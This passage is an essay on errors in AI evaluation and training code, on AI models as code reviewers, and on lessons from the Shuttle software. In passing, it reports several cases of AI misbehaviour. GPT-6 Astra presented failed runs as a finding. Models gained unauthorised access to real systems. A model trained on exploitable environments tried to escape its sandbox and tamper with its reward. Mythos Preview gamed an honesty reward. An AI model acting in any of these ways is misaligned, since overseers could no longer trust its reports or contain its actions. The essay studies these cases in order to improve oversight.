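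If the aim is to find a rare and dangerous action, such as deleting a database, the conditions for flagging it should be broad, because a person can check all the false alarms. Estimating how much some behaviour changed the score needs more care, since misses and false alarms both distort the estimate.

### How common such errors are

A handful of public corrections says very little about how often errors occur. An error appears in such a list only if somebody finds it and then publishes it. If evaluators find half of their errors and publish a fifth of those, then five public corrections imply

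$\frac{5}{0.5 \times 0.2} = 50$

errors. If they find and publish 90 percent at each stage, the same five imply about six. Nobody knows which assumption is closer, or how many evaluations companies run without publishing anything.

The organisations in these cases may also be more careful than others. METR publishes its code, its data and a dated list of updates, which makes its mistakes easier to find. The list is incomplete. Its 17 entries include the correction of the penalty but not the scoring bug that affected Sonnet 4.5, which METR announced on social media.

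Reviews that examined every task give better figures, such as 25 faulty tasks out of 50 in τ-bench. But that figure comes from one benchmark, in which other researchers had already reported faults. It is also a rate of faulty tasks, which may have little to do with how often a company's evaluation code is faulty.

Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of each benchmark's known problems, because the findings are scattered across blog posts, papers and social media. The register would also give evaluators material for a shared checklist of past mistakes.

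## AI models as reviewers of code

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people don't read code any faster than before. IBM's inspectors read about 125 lines of systems code an hour when preparing for an inspection. If careful review is to keep up, AI models will have to do some of it. Their usefulness as reviewers depends on how many errors they catch and whether they miss the same ones as the models that wrote the code.

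### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to code review at one software company when AI began to write its code. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it goes into the program. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

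In early 2025 an active developer made about 21 pull requests a month, and by April 2026 about 44. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI, and their median length had grown from 35 lines to 61. If every pull request had been of median length, reading one developer's monthly output at IBM's rate would have taken about 6 hours in early 2025 and 22 hours in April 2026.

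The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with AI review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

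The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are especially weak for silent errors, because people undo a change only once they know it is wrong. The DeepSpeed error that left most mini-batches out of the update would not have shown up in these counts for well over a year.

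The study also didn't measure how many errors the AI reviewers caught. For that, researchers need material with known faults.

### How an agent audits a benchmark

In the largest test of this kind, Wang and colleagues used a system of AI agents called Auto Benchmark Audit. The system looks for anything that would make a benchmark task unfair, whereas OpenAI's scan for graded reasoning looked for one known fault.

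It works in two stages. One agent downloads the benchmark's code and data and arranges each task in a standard form, with its instructions, its environment and its reference solution. A second agent then examines the files from a command line and looks for three kinds of fault:

- instructions that leave out something the grader requires
- an environment that lacks something the task needs, such as a program the instructions tell the agent to use
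- a grader that rejects correct answers, accepts wrong ones or has the wrong reference answer

For each fault, the agent must cite the file that contains the evidence, explain how the fault would affect the results, and suggest a fix. It also rates each fault's severity. A major fault makes the task unsolvable, while someone with enough expertise could work around a minor one.

Wang and colleagues ran the audit with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were ones that AI companies commonly report for new models, and the rest came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7 percent of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1 percent.

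Mathematics and programming had the lowest rates of major faults, at 13 and 14 percent. The rate was highest in the 22 benchmarks on safety and alignment, where the agent flagged 42.2 percent of 3,900 tasks. About half of the faults it reported in those benchmarks were in the scoring. Wang and colleagues attribute this to complex grading, which often depends on another model's judgement.

The severity scale fits safety tests poorly in one respect. A grader that gives points to an agent that does nothing, as in τ-bench, doesn't make the task unsolvable, so by the scale's definition it isn't clearly a major fault. An auditor of safety evaluations would need a scale based on how much a fault could change the evaluation's conclusion.

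These figures come from reading the files alone. In a second mode, the agent also reads transcripts and test results from earlier runs. Wang and colleagues tried both modes on eight benchmarks, and the agent found more major faults in the second. On average, it reported only 53 percent of those faults as major when it read the files alone. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, since two audits in the same mode would also disagree, but the result fits the argument that evaluators should read transcripts as well as code.

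### How often the auditor was wrong

Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of the findings by hand:

| Findings checked | Number | Correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults, files only | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults, files only | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults in SWE-bench Verified, with transcripts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

If 73 percent of the major findings are correct across all the benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major fault would be about 19 percent, not 26, and in the safety benchmarks about 31 percent, not 42. This correction is rough because the files-only samples came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and because a task with several findings is still faulty if only one of them is right.

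Even so, these are better odds than in IBM's search of the Shuttle software, where about half of the flags were false alarms.

To estimate what the agent misses, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with three lists of faults that other people had already identified. One list came from the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that a model completes from a command line. The other two came from BenchGuard, a rival audit tool, and cover the research-code benchmarks BixBench, which tests data analysis in biology, and ScienceAgentBench, which tests programs that analyse scientific data. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 for all three benchmarks.

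| Benchmark | Known faults | Found | Found at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 14 (67%) | 17 (81%) |
| BixBench | 24 | 15 (63%) | 19 (79%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 10 (83%) | 11 (92%) |

The agent fully identified 39 of 57 known faults, or 68 percent. Hatton's engineers found about 53 percent each, which suggests that an AI reviewer can be about as useful as one competent person. The engineers inspected different material, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent is the better reviewer.

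Between 41 and 58 percent of the agent's findings matched the lists. The others may still have been correct, because the lists were incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on Terminal-Bench tasks that the maintainers had not repaired, 8 proved correct. The 68 percent may be too high, because the lists omit any fault that both people and the agent overlooked.

Unlike the experiments on checklists for human reviewers, none of these tests compared the agent's performance with and without its list of fault types, so they don't show how much of its success came from the list.

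### A bug that passed human and AI review

A review can also fail because the reviewer sees too little of the code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from March 2026. Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break. The change was meant to make resuming cheaper, but the tool deleted older reasoning again on every later turn.

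Anthropic didn't publish the faulty code, but the error amounts to something like this:

```
if idle_minutes > 60:
    clearing = True
if clearing:
    delete_old_reasoning()
```

The code never sets `clearing` back to `False`. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The same error in an evaluation harness could make a model look less capable on long tasks.

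The Shuttle's lock-up also came from a value that nothing reset. The first of the seven questions, "What starts the activity, and what ends it?", covers this error. But the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Finding the cause took more than a week, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions.

Afterwards, Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer again on the changes that had caused the problems. When given the other repositories needed to understand the change, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The bug involved the tool's handling of past messages, the interface through which it calls the model, and the model's extended reasoning. Anthropic is now letting its reviewer read additional repositories.

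This result covers only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts Opus 4.7 needed or how many false alarms it raised on harmless changes. Still, it suggests a simple way to use past mistakes. A company could collect every faulty change that passed review, add harmless changes to count false alarms, and run each new AI reviewer on the collection. It would have to repeat the test whenever it switched models, because an older model's detection rate is a poor guide to a newer one's.

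Two other changes made Claude Code worse, and a code review could hardly have caught either. Anthropic deliberately made the model reason less by default to save time. It also instructed the model to write at most 25 words between actions, after several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic discovered the harm, a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, only after it ran more evaluations and removed the instructions one line at a time.

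### An old mistake by a new author

AI models also make mistakes when they run evaluations. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

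This combines two errors that people have made: setting a limit too low for the model and counting a missing answer as a real one. GPT-6 Astra had the results and misread them. A second copy asked to review the experiment might well misread them the same way, even though it might count as independent under the aviation standard.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Long before AI wrote code, engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from the same specification. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If there are three versions and they fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

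In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later led the committee on the Shuttle's software, published a test of that assumption. They had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same document and did not communicate. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

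If version $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of the inputs, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$

The first product is the chance that no version fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. Multiplying $P$ by a million gives the expected number of shared failures. The actual number was significantly higher. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused the majority of the shared failures.

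The result started a long argument. Later theoretical work supported it, on the grounds that some inputs are harder for everyone, so even programmers who never talk to each other will tend to fail on the same ones. Others asked whether this made the method useless. Hatton, whose inspection data appeared earlier, found in a partial replication that failures were not independent, but argued that several versions could still be worth having.

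Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the original specification and made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The 200 tests were passed by 48 programs. Of these programs, 27 never failed on the million random inputs, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

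If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 inputs on which at least two of them failed, but there were 429. Using different agent systems did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) also contains all three points. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but the faulty programs output that they don't.

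An AI reviewer that would have made this mistake itself will probably approve it in someone else's code, whichever company trained the reviewer. Testing the code against a separately calculated answer would expose the mistake.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, with a majority vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this strong evidence for the method, and cutting failures by two-thirds is certainly useful. But with independent failures, the average for a group would have been at most about

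$\frac{3 \times 387^2}{10^6} \approx 0.45$

so the groups still failed about 290 times as often as the original theory predicted. The experiment used a single specification and only one program from each combination, so the exact figures could be quite different elsewhere.

### What a second reviewer adds

The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss

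$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$

or 4 percent. If they miss exactly the same errors, they both miss 20 percent and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$

where $p$ is the share each misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

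A weaker second reviewer can be more valuable than a stronger one if it has different blind spots. If the first reviewer misses 20 percent of errors, a second who misses half of them, independently of the first, brings the combined figure down to 10 percent. That is better than adding a reviewer who misses only 20 percent but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's. A person who has time for only a quick review may therefore catch more of the errors an AI reviewer misses than a second AI model would.

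### Whether AI reviewers overlap

Reviews of scientific papers offer some evidence on how large the correlation might be. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time. The figure was 3.4 percent for two human reviewers and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI reviewer.

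An AI reviewer overlapped with a person only slightly more than two people overlapped with each other. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. This supports adding an AI reviewer to human ones, but gives less reason to add a second or third AI reviewer. However, overlap in what reviewers notice doesn't show that they miss the same things. Code also differs from scientific papers in that a reviewer can often run it to settle a disagreement.

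A model may also be too lenient with its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found such a bias when eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it, and even models with some of the weakest answers favored their own.

Not all models favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), several models that were good at recognising the better answer, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked their own answers down. Three others showed little bias either way. Ranking answers differs from looking for a specific error, so these results don't measure how often a model would approve its own faulty code.

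A company could measure both problems with seeded errors. Suppose it places 50 errors in its evaluation code and each of two AI reviewers misses 10. If the misses are independent, both reviewers should miss about 2 of the same errors. If they miss 8 of the same errors, the second reviewer has found only 2 that the first missed, and the company should probably replace it with a different model or a person. If each model writes some of the faulty code, the test would also show whether it misses more errors in its own code than in code by others.

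## Which check would have caught which error

The table lists 19 of the errors described so far in rough order of discovery, with three undated ones at the end. The last column gives a judgement, made with hindsight, of what would have caught each error: an independent reader, a checklist item, an automated test, transcript reading, or none of these.

| Error | Where it lay | Visible in the code? | Similar error known? | What found it | What would probably have found it sooner |
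|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle lock-up, 1981 | Flight code | Yes | Yes, milder ones | Crew simulator | Checklist item |
| Shuttle limit of 1.61 g, 1982 | Flight code | Yes, beside the requirements | None on record | Crew simulator | Automated test |
| Shuttle jets without propellant, 1986 | Flight code | Yes | Yes | Code review for a later change | Independent reader for dismissed flags |
| Flipped sign, 2019 | Reward code | Yes | None on record | People, after training | Automated test |
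| Average of averages, 2021 | Training library | Yes | None on record | Outside developers | Automated test |
| BLOOM's drifting copies, 2022 | Training library | Yes | None on record | Developers, by chance | Automated test |
| τ-bench passes an empty reply, 2025 | Grader | Yes | None on record | Outside researchers | Automated test |
| Opus 4 discouraged from revealing harmful reasoning, 2025 | Company policy | No | None on record | METR's questions | None of these |
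| SWE-bench Verified's narrow tests, 2026 | Grader | Yes, beside the task description | Yes | Second review of tasks that o3 kept failing | Transcript reading |
| METR's penalty, 2026 | Analysis code | Yes | None on record | Not stated | Independent reader |
| Context limit too low, 2026 | Harness settings | Yes | None on record | Anthropic, during evaluations | Checklist item |
| Reasoning leaks in later Claude models, 2026 | Reward code | Yes | Yes | Anthropic | Automated test |
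| Claude Code's flag that never resets, 2026 | Product code | Yes, beside other repositories | Yes | Anthropic, after complaints | Independent reader with all the code |
| OpenAI's graders see the reasoning, 2026 | Reward code | Yes | Yes | Automated scan | Automated test |
| DeepSpeed's dropped mini-batches, 2026 | Training library | Yes | Yes | Outside researchers | Automated test |
| Goblins, 2026 | Aim of the reward | No | None on record | OpenAI, by counting words | Transcript reading |
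| Google's penalty reaches the reasoning | Reward code | Yes | Unclear | Not stated | Automated test |
| Refusals scored as failures | Harness | Yes | None on record | Transcript reading | Transcript reading |
| Missing Python packages | Test machine | No | None on record | Transcript reading | Transcript reading |

Somebody who knew what to look for could have seen 16 of the 19 errors in the code. But reading the material apparently found only two of them, the errors involving the Shuttle jets and SWE-bench Verified's tests. The Shuttle case is uncertain because Orr credits a code review in one place and a verification test in another. The gap is partly due to hindsight, which makes any error look obvious, and partly because no independent reader seems to have looked at the code in many of these cases.

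An automated test is the best choice for nine of the errors, and most of these tests are simple. The developer runs the code on an input with a known result, or runs the same data through it in two ways that should give the same result. Somebody still has to think of the test and remember to run it, and a checklist can help with that.

Running the code also settles questions that reading it leaves open. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a user who asked the model whether a program needed a certain placeholder message. The model read the code and gave two confident but contradictory explanations. A single test request then showed that the placeholder wasn't needed.

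### Ten questions from past errors

The following checklist is new, and nobody has tried it on real code. Each question comes from an error described earlier and is listed with the year that error became known.

1. What starts this routine, what ends it, and what happens if it runs again? (Shuttle lock-up, 1981)
2. Which gets the higher reward, a good answer or a terrible one? (flipped sign, 2019)
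3. What does the code divide by, and does the update change if the same data is split differently? (average of averages, 2021)
4. Does the grader check anything that the instructions don't mention, or fail to check anything that they do? (the original SWE-bench, 2024)
5. Which answers, files and networks can the model reach? (KernelBench, 2025)
6. What score does an empty answer get? (τ-bench, 2025)
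7. By how much does the reward, or the choice of training data, change if only the reasoning changes? (Claude Opus 4, 2025)
8. What is each term in the final calculation for? (METR's penalty, 2026)
9. Which limits does the run impose, and what are the model's own limits? (context limit, 2026)
10. How does the harness record a refusal, a timeout or a crash? (AI Security Institute, 2026)

The seventh question mentions training data because Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview lists another exception to the company's rule against training on the reasoning, besides the error in the reward code. Some transcripts used in an earlier stage of training had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. If a filter discards transcripts in which a model admits to cheating, the next model learns from fewer admissions, even though no reward has changed.

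The checklist has no question for some errors in the table. A reviewer can't find the goblins by reading code, and a program can compare BLOOM's copies far more reliably than a person.

### Would earlier errors have supplied the question?

A fair test of such a list uses only the questions that existed at the time. For each of the 15 dated errors after the lock-up, the table below shows whether an earlier error had supplied a matching question before the fault was discovered.

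| Matching question from an earlier error | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | Limit of 1.61 g, flipped sign, average of averages, BLOOM's copies, τ-bench's empty reply, Opus 4's discouraged reasoning, METR's penalty, context limit, goblins |
| Yes, but apparently nobody applied it to all the code | Leaks in later Claude models, Claude Code's flag, OpenAI's graders, dropped mini-batches |
| Yes, and reviewers applied it without success | Shuttle jets, SWE-bench Verified's narrow tests |

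So a checklist made only from earlier errors would have covered six of the 15. In four of those six, the lesson was available but nobody had applied it to the affected code. The average-of-averages error moved from the first group to the second over time. Nobody had a checklist question for it in 2021, but it stayed in widely used software for years after one developer noticed it.

Two more errors from 2026 belong in the second group. GPT-6 Astra treated empty answers as a finding, which the sixth question covers. In the other error, which had worse consequences, an outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions told the model it had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The fifth question covers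 this error, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to check the network settings before every evaluation.

The test overstates how well the list works, because whoever worded the questions already knew about the later errors. The fault in KernelBench was that correct results stayed in a chip's memory. Somebody writing a question about it in 2025 might have asked only whether the harness clears the memory between tasks, which would not have led anyone to check for an internet connection. The seven Shuttle questions were useful because their writers could generalise from several similar errors.

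The public record also makes some lessons look newer than they were. A company may have seen flipped signs or limits set too low many times without publishing them, and its own checklist could include them.

### The Shuttle search and Anthropic's freeze

IBM searched every module within weeks of the lock-up, and 15 years later the group still checked for other instances of an error after finding one. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes a rounding error that stopped the Shuttle's robot arm in crew-training software. The group looked for the same mistake elsewhere and found eight places where it might matter. Seven were harmless, but the eighth could have interrupted communication with the ground at a critical time.

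Anthropic took longer to search everything. In February 2026, it disclosed the first leak in Opus 4.6. A search of all that model's reward code would probably also have exposed the larger leak, if it covered every kind of task. It might also have protected part of Mythos Preview's training, which was under way that month.

Anthropic did the full search in April, after tracing the leak to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments. It stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software, wrote a specification that every reward and environment must meet, and asked the environments' owners to test and repair them. Each repaired environment then had to pass a new review. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including misconfiguration, reward hacks and broken tasks.

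This is the closest match to the 1981 search among the AI cases. The Shuttle reviewer had explained away the error in the fuel system, and reviewers at Anthropic similarly dismissed some of the automated monitors' flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

A single search is also less useful to Anthropic than it was to IBM. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so the results of one search would soon be out of date. The check has to run automatically on every new environment, like OpenAI's scan for graded reasoning.

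### Why flight software is easier to review

The Shuttle's reviewers could compare the code with very detailed requirements. According to Fishman, the specifications filled 40,000 pages for 420,000 lines of code, or about one page for every ten lines. A change that let the Shuttle navigate by satellite took 6,366 lines and had a 2,500-page specification.

These requirements changed over time. The National Research Council describes 15 years of changes to the engines, landing sites and emergency procedures. The Shuttle's advantage was that NASA and the programmers agreed on each change in writing before anyone wrote the code. AI researchers often find out what a score should measure only after seeing the first results. But some requirements don't depend on the research, such as Anthropic's new specification and a rule that the reward must not depend on the reasoning.

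Safety measurements also often lack a known right answer. An engineer can work out whether a valve should be open, but nobody knows Opus 4.6's true time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares several reasonable ways of fitting the curve used to estimate it, and the results for that model differ by a factor of about 1.5. The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length.

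A reviewer could still have objected to METR's penalty, but would have found it harder to say what should replace it. When METR tested the methods on tasks left out of the fit, the best method gave every model the same slope. This also restricts the slopes, but it pulls them towards a shared value instead of zero.

NASA also worked more slowly than AI companies, which change their code every day. It normally had six to nine months between receiving a new version of the flight software and flying it, and used that time for its own tests and crew training. But slow changes can also accumulate into an error. In 1984 Orr's colleagues noticed that changes made since the first flight had altered the timing of the commands that release the boosters and the fuel tank. If two pieces of code ran in the same cycle, the "fire" command could come too late after the "arm" command. IBM expected the hardware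 to tolerate the delay, but a test within hours of a planned launch showed that it would not, and NASA postponed the flight for a repair. Orr puts the chance of the error occurring at one in six.

Training also hides some of its own faults. Redwood Research points out that training generally pushes a model to look good, which can make a problem harder to see without removing the harm. Repairing flight code removes the fault, but a fault in training code changes the model, and that change remains after the repair.

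To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved that badly. But all 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment shows what training on many faulty environments can do, not the effect of a few faults in a normal training run.

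Sometimes a developer can undo the damage. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments. This worked because the symptom was visible, whereas a model that has learned to leave something out of its reasoning gives no such sign.

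Errors in evaluation code are easier to fix because they don't change the model. Anthropic could rerun its AI research tasks after correcting the context limit.

### What the Shuttle's error rate cost

By Fishman's account, the Shuttle group had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year in 1996. For a program of 420,000 lines, that is

$\frac{\$35{,}000{,}000}{420{,}000} \approx \$83$

per line per year, and one employee for every 1,600 lines or so. Per line, it was among the most expensive software organisations in the United States. The money paid for the whole process, of which code review was only a part. About a third of the work on a change came before anyone wrote any code.

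The last three versions of the program had one error each, and the last 11 had 17 errors in total. Fishman estimates that a commercial program of the same complexity would have had 5,000, but he gives no source for this number. His counts include only the errors found by 1996.

The group took a long time to reach the low rate. Before the first flight in 1981, it had recorded 2,764 errors in versions it had released for testing and training. Orr estimates that about 55 of them could have killed a crew. An AI company that copied the process could not expect the 1996 error rate in its first year.

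The process also depended on experienced people. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a later presentation on the project, lists low morale and an unstable workforce as problems, mostly between 1993 and 1998. Fishman's article, published in the middle of that period, mentions neither.

Evaluation code does not need the Shuttle group's full process. Suppose the code behind a company's safety measurements has 30,000 lines. At the Shuttle group's cost per line, the full process would cost $2.5 million a year in 1996 prices. Four people inspecting the same code at IBM's rate for systems programming would spend about 1,500 hours in total, less than one person's working year. Reviewing later changes would take additional time. For training environments, Redwood estimated that a process to catch leaked reasoning would take a couple of person-weeks. That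 now looks too low, since Anthropic spent a month on its overhaul, though that month also covered many other repairs.

### Ritual and delay

A common objection to mandatory review is that people stop taking it seriously. The checklists that made no clear difference in the security experiment give this some support, as do the approvals without comments at the company that doubled its output. If everyone must review code that rarely matters, they will probably sign off without checking it.

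The other common objection is that review slows research. Ted Keller, who managed the Shuttle group, conceded to Fishman that its process stifled creativity. He wanted people to be creative in improving the process, not in writing the software. That approach suits a program with a single purpose, but a researcher who tries ten scoring methods in a week and discards nine would gain little from having each one inspected.

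Poor checks also cause delays. Besides the month in April, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the incidents with real computer systems. It also stopped outside security evaluations of unreleased models until new precautions were in place. Earlier reviews might not have prevented all of these delays, but less review does not always make research faster.

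The usual reply to both objections is that only the code behind safety measurements needs independent review. Researchers could experiment without review until a result is about to support a decision, such as whether to release a model. Reviewers would have little code to read and would know why it matters, so they should be less likely to approve it unread.

The difficulty is deciding which code to review. The Shuttle programme limited its analysis of mixed precision to safety-critical functions and so missed the rendezvous error. Anthropic's leaks were partly in reward code for office work, which would not have seemed like a safety measurement. A better rule is to review any code that could change a safety result or the evidence behind it, such as the model's reasoning.

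By that rule, graders, harnesses and analysis code should get a full independent review. Most training environments would need only an automated test of the few properties that safety measurements rely on, and people would read the environments that fail.
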